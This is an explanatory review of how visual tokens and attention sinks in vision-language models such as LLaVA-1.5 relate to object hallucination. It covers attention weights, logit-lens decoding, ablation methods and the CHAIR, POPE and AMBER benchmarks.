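# How a few visual tokens affect the answers and hallucinations of vision-language models

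## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how hallucination is measured

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all accept images, and researchers have released many smaller models, such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, that anyone can download. In most of the downloadable models, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a large language model processes those vectors alongside the words of the question.

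Vision-language models sometimes name things that are not in the picture. For example, a model may mention a microwave when describing a photograph of a kitchen without one. Researchers call this object hallucination, and some have looked for its cause in the vectors that represent the image. Each image has hundreds or thousands of these vectors. A handful can receive most of the model's attention, and deleting a handful can remove an invented object from the answer, but these are often two different groups of vectors.

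### From pixels to visual tokens

Most of the experiments use LLaVA-1.5, a model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It consists of a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network called a projector that connects them.

The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the variant as ViT-L/14, where 14 is the width in pixels of each square patch. Since 336 divided by 14 is 24, the encoder cuts the image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all. The patches then pass through the encoder's 24 layers, and each comes out as a vector of 1,024 numbers.

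The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own word vectors are longer and mean different things. The projector, a two-layer network, converts them. The original LLaVA used a single matrix instead, according to *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). In the larger LLaVA-1.5 that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the projector turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. Each output vector is a visual token that stands for one patch. It has the same length as the vector for a word or word fragment, but it need not correspond to any word.

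The last part is Vicuna, a language model whose 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Its input is fixed system text, followed by the visual tokens, the question and whatever part of the answer the model has already written (Wang, Yang and colleagues, *Same Attention, Different Truths*, 2026). From the final vector at the last position, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. It picks one entry, appends it to the input and repeats.

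Two details of this pipeline matter for almost every experiment on visual tokens. First, information flows between all the patches inside the encoder, so the token for a patch of tablecloth may also carry information about the plate next to it or the scene as a whole. Each token comes from one patch, but its content corresponds only roughly to that patch. Second, a mask in the language model stops each position from drawing on later ones. Because the question comes after the image, it can't change the internal states of the visual tokens, and any selection of relevant patches has to happen at the later text positions.

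Other models differ mainly in the number of tokens. In *EAZY*, a study of hallucination in three models, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) count 256 visual tokens for Shikra and 2,880 for LLaVA-NeXT. Shikra's input is 224 pixels wide, which at 14 pixels per patch would give a 16 by 16 grid. The LLaVA-NeXT figure is five times 576, which fits a scheme Liu and colleagues had already tried for high-resolution images. In that scheme, the model encodes several tiles of the picture separately and adds a shrunken copy of the whole for context. Ten tokens are thus about 4 percent of an image's tokens in Shikra and about a third of 1 percent in LLaVA-NeXT.

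### What an attention weight measures

Attention is the step that moves information from one position to another. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, each position produces three vectors by multiplying its current state with learned matrices. The query works like a search term, the key like a label that search terms can match, and the value is the content that a position passes on. For a position *t* drawing on itself and the earlier positions *j*, the computation is

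$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j$$

The dot product of a query and a key gives a score. Dividing by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>*, the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive attention weights that sum to one. The output *o<sub>t</sub>* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight.

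Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A patch therefore has a separate attention value for every head, in every layer, for every word the model writes. Researchers have to average over some of these values or choose among them. Che and colleagues, for example, average over the heads of a layer.

The formula also shows why a weight is an incomplete measure of what a token does. Suppose a position draws on three tokens, with vectors of only two numbers:

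| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | (3, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 |

The output is the sum of the products, (0.67, 0.60). Token A receives 70 percent of the attention but adds almost nothing to the output. Setting its value vector to zero only changes the output to (0.60, 0.60). A heatmap of attention weights would still show A as the brightest spot.

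In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found a real case of this in BERT, an older text-only model. BERT's input contains a separator token that marks the end of a passage, and many attention heads give it very large weights. Earlier researchers had noticed that changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone, on 992 text sequences from Wikipedia, and found that the separator contributed little. Its weight was negatively correlated with the length of its transformed value vector (rank correlation −0.69), while for ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). So the weight is least reliable as a measure of contribution for special tokens that receive a lot of attention. Vision-language models also have tokens of this kind, called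 visual attention sinks.

This is why it is useful to distinguish attention from influence, which is how much the output changes when someone removes or alters a token. Many papers do not make this distinction. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) defines a "visual attention ratio" to quantify how strongly a generated word interacts with the image in a given head, and interprets a higher ratio as a greater contribution from the image tokens. That interpretation may often be correct, but it is an assumption that the ratio itself cannot test.

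A token's influence also depends on what the experimenter does to it. With the same invented numbers, if token A is removed from the softmax altogether, the weights of B and C rise to two thirds and one third, because they must again sum to one. The output becomes (2, 2), about three times as long as before. Token A has almost no content, but it had been absorbing weight that now goes to B and C.

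### Reading a visual token with the logit lens

Attention weights give no indication of what information a visual token holds. The commonest tool for that is the logit lens. In normal operation, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an output matrix to get a score for each vocabulary entry. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from some intermediate layer, and at any position, including that of a visual token:

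$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h^{(l)})$$

Here *h*<sup>(l)</sup> is the token's state after layer *l* and *W<sub>U</sub>* is the output matrix. The result is a ranking of words for one patch of the image.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports the surprising result that image tokens can be decoded into words, even though the model isn't trained to predict words at image positions. It also reports that these words are often more specific than the name of the object. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens inside a plate decode to nothing useful in the early layers, and to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on.

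Many visual tokens do not decode to the object they show. When *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing* extended the test to the small model Qwen2-VL-2B, using 253 photographs, an average of 6.5 percent of visual tokens decoded to the correct object class in the best layer. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found image patches that decoded to commas, "a" and "in" in late layers. After the researchers subtracted a component they attribute to a general textual bias, the same patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck", so the plain logit lens had missed information that was present. Decoding a concept from a token is therefore fairly good evidence that the token carries it, but failing to do so is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Neither result shows that the model uses the concept when it writes its answer.

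### Testing influence by intervention

Researchers find out what the model uses by changing something and running the model again. There are a few kinds of intervention, and they are less interchangeable than they look.

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Their weights become zero, and the other positions share all the weight, as in the invented example. The visual tokens stay in the sequence. *What's in the Image?* (2024) used knockout to cut the flow of information from the image to the question, from the image to the answer, or both, starting from a chosen layer. Cutting only the path from the image to the answer leaves an indirect route open, because the question's tokens can pick up visual information and pass it on.

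A second method is to overwrite the visual token before it enters the language model, usually with a vector of zeros. The position remains, and in later layers it can still take in information from earlier positions. Zeros are also an unusual input, so the answer might change because of the replacement and not because the original token is gone. Che and colleagues checked this on images that reliably produce hallucinations, overwriting the five visual tokens that received the most attention from each hallucinated word. Zeros removed 74 percent of the hallucinated objects. Other replacements had most of the same effect, with 67 percent removed by the average of all visual tokens, 63 percent by a random other token and 61 percent by a neighbouring one.

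Another method is to hide the patches in the image itself, for instance by painting them black or in the image's average colour. This comes closest to testing what the model would do if that part of the scene were not visible. Because the encoder mixes information between patches, though, painting over one patch can also change the tokens of others. Zeroing tokens has the opposite weakness, since it leaves in place whatever the encoder has already copied from the target patch into other tokens. The two methods gave similar results in one comparison by Che and colleagues, although in principle they could differ widely. The share of captions with an invented object was 49.6 percent with no intervention, 38.8 percent with zeroed tokens, 39.0 percent with zeroed image patches, and 40.4 percent when the zeroing took place between the encoder and the projector.

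Finally, one can drop tokens from the sequence altogether, as methods for speeding up these models do.

All of these need a control that removes a similar number of tokens chosen another way, because removing forty tokens from anywhere may do some damage. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing* included such controls for object recognition. Ablating the tokens on an object and their neighbours, 33.4 tokens on average, reduced the model's ability to identify the object more than ablating 40 random tokens or 40 tokens selected by a gradient-based importance score.

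Null results also need careful interpretation. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) switched off single attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found no significant change for most samples. The paper explains that many heads carry the visual information at once, so removing any one of them has little effect. Removing a single visual token could also have little effect if several patches carry the same evidence.

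*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a positive knockout result shows how far performance degrades without a path, which is not quite the same as showing that the model relies on that path in normal operation. Causal patching complements knockout by replacing the internal states of the image tokens with states that carry different content, then checking whether the answer shifts towards what that content implies.

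### Counting invented objects

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) use "object hallucination" to mean that a description contains objects inconsistent with the image or absent from it. Like most of the literature, they leave out errors of colour, number and position. This narrow definition is practical because a program can check whether a description meets it.

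The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It relies on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined every object from a list of 80 types and written several captions. The program extracts the object words from the model's caption, maps synonyms to the 80 types ("player" becomes "person") and compares them with the outlines and the human captions. Two scores result, both better when lower:

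$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a person at a kitchen sink with a bowl and an oven, and a model writes, "A woman washes a bowl at the sink, beside an oven and a microwave." The caption mentions five listed objects (person, bowl, sink, oven, microwave), but the microwave is not in the photograph. CHAIR-I is therefore 1/5, or 0.20, and CHAIR-S is 1. If a second caption names three listed objects, all present in its image, the scores for the pair are 1/8 and 1/2. If the first caption also mentioned a nonexistent kettle, neither score would change, because kettles are not among the 80 types. A caption that said only "A woman in a kitchen" would get the best possible score, 0, on both measures.

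A real weakness of CHAIR-S is that it tends to rise with caption length, because a longer caption has more chances to contain at least one mistake. Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA first to "Generate a short caption of the image" and then to "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second prompt, the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words and CHAIR-S rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent. Caption length also explains part of the gap between old results and new ones. Rohrbach and colleagues scored single-sentence captions and found hallucinations in 7.4 to 17.7 percent of them, whereas recent papers such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) ask for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens and score it as one caption.

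Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the set-up looks the same. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with no intervention, on 500 random MSCOCO images, Che and colleagues report a CHAIR-S of 49.6 and Wang and colleagues report 49.8, but their CHAIR-I scores are 14.4 and 20.4. That six-point gap is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this field report, so only comparisons within a paper are good evidence. Some papers also mix up the metrics' names. *EAZY* labels the caption formula CHAIR-I, although the size of its numbers fits the usual definitions.

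Li and colleagues proposed POPE in response to CHAIR's instability. Instead of free text, it uses yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", with three per image about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from objects common across the dataset, or, in the "adversarial" setting, from objects that often appear together with those in the image. The adversarial setting is the most interesting here because it tests for the contextual prior, the learned expectation that certain objects occur together. The original test used 500 images. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 27,000 questions across three datasets.

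The usual POPE score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects the model confirms. The score can mislead because a model that answers "yes" to every question still gets 66.7. Several early models did nearly that. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99 percent of the adversarial questions and scored 67.0, while LLaVA-1.5-7B reaches 84.2 in the same setting, according to Liu and colleagues. POPE is much less sensitive to wording than CHAIR, but it tests something narrower, since the question names the object and the answer is a single word. Che and colleagues note that naming the object may change where the model's attention goes. A method that works on long descriptions may do little on POPE, and vice versa.

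The third common benchmark is *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It has 1,004 images, chosen to avoid overlap with models' training data, and its annotations include background objects such as floors and carpets. It scores free descriptions on four measures. CHAIR, as before, is the share of mentioned objects that are invented, and Hal is the share of responses with at least one invented object. Cover is the share of annotated objects that the response mentions, so a model that avoids errors by saying little scores low on it. Cog measures how often responses mention absent objects that the annotators had listed in advance as likely to be hallucinated. LLaVA-1.5 scored 7.8 percent on CHAIR, 51.0 on Cover, 36.4 on Hal and 4.2 on Cog. A separate set of yes-or-no questions covers existence, attributes and relations. When asked directly about the absent objects on the annotators' list,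 LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied 71.5 percent of them.

### Why the evidence comes from open models

These benchmarks need only a model's answers, so they can test commercial systems whose internals are unpublished. *AMBER*, for example, includes results for OpenAI's GPT-4V. Painting over part of a photograph before uploading it also requires no access to the model's internals. The other methods need the model's weights, because an interface that returns only text gives no way to read attention, apply the logit lens, block a path or zero a token.

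LLaVA-1.5 became the standard subject largely because it is accessible. Its developers used only public data, released the code and the model, and trained the larger version in about a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The simple design also helps, since each visual token traces back to one square of the image. As a result, much of what researchers know about visual tokens comes from a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Some recent work uses newer models. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* uses Qwen3-VL-4B, but that model is also small, and nobody outside the companies can run the same tests on the largest commercial systems.

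## How unevenly attention is spread over an image, and whether this goes with hallucination

Vision-language models spread their attention very unevenly over an image. If LLaVA-1.5 spread its visual attention evenly, each of its 576 visual tokens would receive 0.17 percent of it. Researchers have measured the unevenness in several ways since 2024. Some report that attention is more concentrated on a few tokens when a model names an object that isn't there, while others report that it is more dispersed.

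### Attention on blank images

A blank image makes a simple test, because no part of it is more relevant than any other. In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, images in which every pixel was the same. They averaged the attention weights over all layers at the first word of the response. In both models, a few visual tokens, which they called blind tokens, still received much of the attention.

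For ordinary images, they count a token as blind if its attention is more than one standard deviation above the image's average in the layers that attend most to visual tokens. This standard is loose because the threshold depends on how much the weights vary within each image, so even a mildly uneven distribution will almost always contain some blind tokens.

Woo and colleagues then set the blind tokens to zero and found that the model's scores for the possible answers hardly changed. Zeroing all the other visual tokens often moved a yes-or-no answer close to 50:50. They concluded that tokens with low attention often hold the details that distinguish objects. But the comparison is unbalanced, because the second test probably removed many more tokens than the first. At most half the tokens can have attention a full standard deviation above the mean, and usually far fewer do when attention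 is very skewed. The results show that the blind tokens alone are not enough to answer the questions, but they don't compare the effect of a blind token with that of an ordinary one.

Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, argued that attention weights from individual layers are a poor guide to a token's importance, because tokens keep exchanging information as they pass through the network. They instead used relevancy maps, which trace each input token's contribution through all the layers to the output word. When they gave InstructBLIP a black image and the request "Please describe the image," fewer than 10 percent of the visual tokens accounted for more than 50 percent of the relevancy. Other meaningless images and queries gave similar results.

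InstructBLIP has only 32 visual tokens, so the finding concerns at most three of them. A module called a Q-Former produces these tokens by condensing the whole image into a fixed number of vectors, so the tokens with high relevancy don't correspond to particular patches of the image. A relevancy map follows information further than a single layer's attention weights do, but it is still calculated from the model's internals and doesn't test what happens when a token is missing.

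### Sinks in ten newer models

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurement, covering ten models on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs. Each photograph comes with a box around the object the question is about, so the researchers could separate high-attention tokens that cover the object from those that don't.

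For each layer, they took the attention that each visual token receives from the words of the question and averaged it over heads. They then divided this by the total for all visual tokens:

$$r_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i}, \qquad \text{token } j \text{ is a sink if } n\, r_j \ge 100 \text{ and } j \text{ lies outside the box}$$

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is the averaged attention on token *j* and *n* is the number of visual tokens. A visual attention sink is thus a token outside the target that gets at least 100 times the uniform share. LLaVA-1.5, which was not among the ten, uses 576 visual tokens, so a sink would need about 17 percent of all visual attention, and at most five tokens could reach that at once. Qwen3-VL divides a V\* photograph into about 3,300 tokens, so a sink needs only about 3 percent. InstructBLIP uses 32 tokens, so even a token with all the visual attention would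 get only 32 times the uniform share and could not be a sink. The number of sinks is therefore hard to compare between models that divide images into different numbers of tokens.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results at each model's peak layer, the layer where sinks take the largest share. They exclude the first quarter of the layers when choosing it.

| Model | Language model inside | Sinks per image | Sinks' share of visual attention | Peak layer |
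|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 81% | 28 of 35 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% | 27 of 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% | 29 of 36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% | 30 of 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 66% | 36 of 42 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 63% | 43 of 48 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% | 30 of 36 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% | 27 of 28 |
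| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% | 7 of 28 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 13 of 28 |

In seven of the ten models, between one and five tokens receive from a quarter to four fifths of the visual attention. In the other three, they receive at most 12 percent. Zhang and colleagues separate the two groups at 15 percent, a threshold they chose only for their analysis. They write that smaller models in a family have weaker sinks. This holds for the 2-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but the smallest Gemma-4 model has the largest share in its family. The language model seems to matter more than the vision encoder, since InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder but very different sinks.

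These percentages overstate the sinks' share of the model's total attention, because they come from the most extreme layer and leave out attention to text. Language models usually have a text sink, a text token (often the first) that draws much attention whatever the content. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it receives 74 percent of the attention from the question. If that figure also holds at the peak layer, the visual tokens receive at most 26 percent of the total. The visual sinks, which receive 66 percent of the attention to the image, would then receive at most about 17 percent of the total. A heatmap drawn over the image alone doesn't show this, because it rescales whatever attention the image receives.

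### How the pattern changes with depth

The results can change completely with the choice of layer. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, asked several questions about the same image and recorded which 5 percent of the visual tokens got the most attention in each layer. They measured the overlap between questions as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. In LLaVA-1.5, 5 percent is about 29 tokens, so two questions that shared 20 of them would have an overlap of 20/38, or 0.53.

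Overlap was high in the early and final layers and lower in between. In one example, attention in the early and final layers fell on nearly the same spots for every question. In the middle layers, it moved to a menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and to a clock for a question about the time.

Zhang and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern. In the Qwen3-VL models and InternVL3.5-8B, sinks appear about halfway through and last until the second-to-last layer. Pixtral has a single sink at a fixed position in the image in every layer after the first few. Gemma-4 has sinks only in layers with a sliding window, where each position can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text and image. The late sinks barely depend on the question. When the researchers replaced each question with a generic prompt, the old and new sets of sinks overlapped by 0.73 to 0.92.

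Both studies suggest that attention follows the question best somewhere in the middle layers, though the depth varies. In all ten models, the most-attended visual token in the first quarter of the layers fell on the target object in at most 9 percent of V\* images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this figure reached 80 percent at the best layer, about halfway through, and dropped to zero at layer 30, where the sinks are strongest. In LLaVA-1.5, Song and Yoo found the least fixed pattern at layer 24 of 32, three quarters of the way through.

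In the last layer, Song and Yoo found a fixed pattern, but Zhang and colleagues found that the sinks collapse in every model except Pixtral. The models may really differ, as the two studies had none in common. The disagreement could also come from how the studies select tokens. Song and Yoo's 5 percent rule always selects the same number of tokens, even when attention is almost even, so the same 29 tokens could rank highest for every question without receiving much attention. Zhang and colleagues' threshold would not count them as sinks.

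### Inert tokens

In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) link the most-attended tokens directly to hallucination. They had five models describe 500 COCO photographs and applied the logit lens to every visual token in every layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token on a mobile phone decoded to nonsense at first and to words like "phone" after layer 20. Some background tokens never made this change and decoded to the same unrelated string, such as "kwiet", in most layers. These tokens also drew a lot of attention.

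To find such tokens automatically, Chen and colleagues first make a list of suspicious words. They score the word that each visual token decodes to most often by multiplying the proportion of layers in which the token decodes to that word, how common the word is among all visual tokens, and how much attention the token gets. Words with unusually high average scores go on the list. A visual token is "inert" if it decodes to listed words in a large enough proportion of layers.

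About 1 percent of visual tokens are inert, or roughly six per image in LLaVA-1.5. About 75 percent of these inert tokens are among the top 5 percent of tokens by attention. This overlap follows partly from the definition of inert tokens, which uses a list of words chosen partly by attention.

The measure that connects these tokens to hallucination is the hijacked attention ratio, computed for one attention head and one generated word:

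$$\text{HAR} = \frac{\text{attention to inert tokens}}{\text{attention to all visual tokens}}$$

For example, a head that gives 20 percent of its attention to the image and 5 percent to inert tokens has a ratio of 0.25. Chen and colleagues calculated the ratio in the 300 heads with the most visual attention and found higher values for hallucinated objects than for real ones. They call the correlation strong but present it as plotted distributions without a coefficient, so it is hard to tell how well the ratio separates the two groups.

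The differences between models don't fit the theory very well. Chen and colleagues find the most severe effect in Shikra and the mildest in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Shikra also has the highest CHAIR-S score, at 56.8. But MiniGPT-4 scores 28.2 and LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 48.2, even though the effect is stronger in MiniGPT-4. Differences in caption length might explain some of this.

It is also unclear how distinct inert tokens are from blind tokens. Chen and colleagues describe the two groups as entirely disjoint, based on a Jaccard distance of 0.83 (one minus the overlap measure that Song and Yoo use). Yet they also report that only 9 percent of inert tokens are unique in this comparison. If "unique" has the same meaning as in their comparison with sinks, about 91 percent of inert tokens are also blind. Both numbers can be right if there are about five times as many blind tokens as inert ones. Blind tokens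 would then be a broad group that contains most of the inert ones, as one would expect from the looser definition of blind tokens.

### Dense and sparse sinks

Two papers seem to disagree about attention sinks, mostly because they use the word "sink" differently. *Vocabulary Hijacking* reports that sinks go with more hallucination, while *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) recommends strengthening the sinks in the first layers.

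*Shallow Focus* calls a visual token a sink in a given head if its average attention from later positions is above a threshold, set at 0.0015 in its analysis. Attention spread evenly over 576 tokens would give each one 0.0017, so an average token can qualify. Under the 2026 definition of 100 times uniform, a sink in LLaVA-1.5 needs at least 0.17 of the visual attention, more than a hundred times the *Shallow Focus* threshold. *Shallow Focus* calls a head "dense" if at least 15 percent of the visual tokens (87 of them) pass the 0.0015 threshold. Dense heads therefore spread their attention widely, while sparse heads concentrate it on a few tokens.

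Most dense heads were in the first two layers. The researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 5,000 COCO images and counted the dense heads among the 32 in each of those layers. Fewer heads were dense when the model produced hallucinated words than when it produced other words. In a smaller test on 150 images, they looked at how the number of sinks varied between heads, and captions with a larger share of densely covered heads had lower CHAIR-I scores. They attribute this to sparse attention missing most of the image.

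In both this study and *Vocabulary Hijacking*, hallucination is more common when attention falls on only a few tokens, though the two measure very different parts of the model. The result from the first two layers is a little puzzling, because Song and Yoo found that attention there hardly changes with the question. The average in *Shallow Focus* also includes attention from other visual tokens, which stays the same while the model writes its answer, so some of the correlation could reflect differences between images. Some images might produce both sparse attention and more mistakes, without one causing the other.

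### Attention entropy

Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, report that the attention of hallucinated words is more dispersed. They do not count individual tokens. A separate segmentation model divides the image into classes such as sofa, dog and wall, and they add up the attention on all the tokens of each class. They then compute the entropy of the result:

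$$\text{SAE} = -\frac{1}{\log |C|} \sum_{c \in C} p(c) \log p(c)$$

Here *C* is the set of classes in the image and *p*(*c*) is the share of visual attention on class *c*. The value is 0 if all the attention is on one class and 1 if every class gets the same amount. Grouping tokens by class makes sense because a large object such as a sofa covers many tokens. If each token counted separately, a model's attention would seem spread out even if it were all on the sofa.

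In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention over the image had higher entropy for hallucinated objects than for real ones, mostly in the middle layers. The map of this difference across layers and heads comes from only two example images. Song and colleagues also run a detection test on captions for 1,000 images, but their score multiplies the total attention on the image by one minus the entropy. A hallucinated word could therefore get a low score because its attention is dispersed or because little of its attention is on the image.

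### Can these findings all be true?

The studies differ in the layers they examine, the unit they count and the measure they apply:

| Study | Where in the model | What it measures | Value for hallucinated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 300 heads with the most visual attention | Share of visual attention on inert tokens | Higher |
| *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* | Layers 1 and 2 | Number of heads that spread attention over many tokens | Lower |
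| Song and colleagues | Mainly middle layers | Entropy over classes of object | Higher |

The apparent contradiction is between the first two rows, where hallucination goes with concentrated attention, and the third, where it goes with dispersed attention. But attention can be concentrated on a few tokens and dispersed over the scene at the same time. Suppose an image has five classes, one of them a sofa that covers 100 tokens, and the model writes two object words:

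| Word | Where its visual attention goes | Share of the top five tokens | Entropy over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sofa" (present) | 80% evenly over the sofa, 5% on each other class | 4% | 0.48 |
| "lamp" (absent) | In each class, 16% on one token and 4% on the rest | 80% | 1.00 |

Attention for the hallucinated lamp is far more concentrated than for the sofa when measured by token, and far more dispersed when measured by class. Under the thresholds in *Shallow Focus*, the sofa's pattern would also count as dense, with 100 tokens above 0.0015, and the lamp's as sparse, with five. All three findings could therefore describe the same behaviour, in which the model attends to a few scattered background tokens when it hallucinates an object and to the whole object when the object is real.

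This is only a possibility, and the numbers are invented to illustrate it. None of the three studies applied the others' measures to its own captions. Doing so in the same layers would be a fairly easy way to test it. The patterns in layers 1 and 2 may also have little to do with those in the middle layers. Entropy over classes can also mislead, because if a single sink on a wall took nearly all the attention, the entropy would be close to zero and the word would look reliable.

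### What a correlation leaves open

Even if the three results fit together, they don't show that uneven attention causes hallucination. If a model writes "lamp" when the image has no lamp, there are no lamp patches to attend to, so the model's attention has to go elsewhere, whatever caused the mistake. Scattered attention may therefore be a result of the mistake.

Position in the caption is another problem. Fazli and colleagues had InstructBLIP describe the images in AMBER and used relevancy maps to measure how much the image as a whole contributed to each object word. The image contributed less to hallucinated words than to true ones. But its contribution also fell as the description went on, and hallucinated words tended to come later. Comparing all true words with all hallucinated words therefore partly compares early words with late ones. The model also gave the hallucinated words lower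 probabilities. A fairer comparison would match words by position and probability, preferably using words from the same image.

Removing tokens is a more direct test. When Chen and colleagues masked the inert tokens, the F1 score on POPE hardly changed. If these tokens caused hallucination by diverting attention from the right objects, we would expect masking them to raise the score. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, because it may not hold for long captions.

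Models can also attend to the relevant evidence and still answer incorrectly, a disconnect that Zhining Liu and colleagues examine in *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026). In Zhang and colleagues' V\* results, the most-attended visual token at Qwen3-VL-4B's best layer was on the target object in 82 percent of images, but the model answered only 73 percent of the questions correctly. If both figures cover the same images, the model attended most to the right object and still answered incorrectly in at least 9 percent of them.

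In Pixtral, the most-attended visual token was never on the target in any layer, because the attention sink always received the most attention. The model still answered half of the questions correctly.

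## Tests on the tokens that attract attention whatever the question

A visual token can receive a lot of attention because it shows the object in the question, or because it is a visual attention sink, which attracts attention whatever the question is. Attention weights alone do not show which reason applies. In InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-2B, which have very weak sinks, Zhang and colleagues found visual tokens that received more than 100 times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly. About 85 percent of these tokens lay on the target object.

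Researchers have therefore looked for signs in a token's internal vector and key that it is a sink. Removing the sinks identified this way barely changes the answers in most models. This suggests that sinks do little, although other experiments show that they hold a good deal of information about the image and that adjusting the attention they receive can change accuracy by several points.

### Massive activations

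In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps for different words about the same photograph. For both "knife" and "cup", some of the attention fell on the same few patches, which showed neither object. Because the locations did not depend on the word, the researchers looked for the cause in the tokens themselves.

Inside the language model, each token's state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. In the irrelevant tokens, entries 1415 and 2533 were enormous compared with the rest. The same two entries were enormous in the marker that opens every input, which is the usual text sink. Researchers call such values massive activations. Kang and colleagues turned this into a score:

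$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in S} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2}}$$

Here *x* is the token's state as it enters a layer, *D* is 4,096, and *S* contains the two sink dimensions, 1415 and 2533. The denominator is the root mean square, the typical size of an entry, so an entry of that size scores 1. A token counts as a sink if its score is at least 20.

The scores are easier to interpret after squaring them and dividing by 4,096, which gives the share of the vector's squared length that lies in a single entry. The highest possible score is 64, for a vector that is zero everywhere else. The table applies this to the values in an example from Kang and colleagues:

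| Token | Score | Share of squared length in one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Visual token on the relevant object | 5.8 | 0.8% |
| (Threshold for a sink) | 20 | 9.8% |
| Irrelevant visual token | 51.6 | 65% |
| Marker that opens the input | 54.7 | 73% |

So the irrelevant visual token looks much more like the opening marker than like another piece of the photograph.

The sink dimensions depend on the language model. They are 2100 and 4743 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had reported dimensions 1415 and 2533 for LLaMA-2-7B, the text-only model from which LLaVA-1.5-7B descends, and LLaVA-1.5-7B kept them after training on images. Kang and colleagues conclude that visual sinks probably inherit the mechanism of text sinks. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the massive activations appear in layer 2 and persist to the last layer.

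Kang and colleagues also describe sinks as background tokens, but most visual tokens lie in the background, so location helps little in predicting which ones will become sinks. On photographs from the Pascal-VOC dataset, 90.5 percent of the sinks lay in the background, compared with 82.9 percent of all visual tokens. On COCO, the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 percent.

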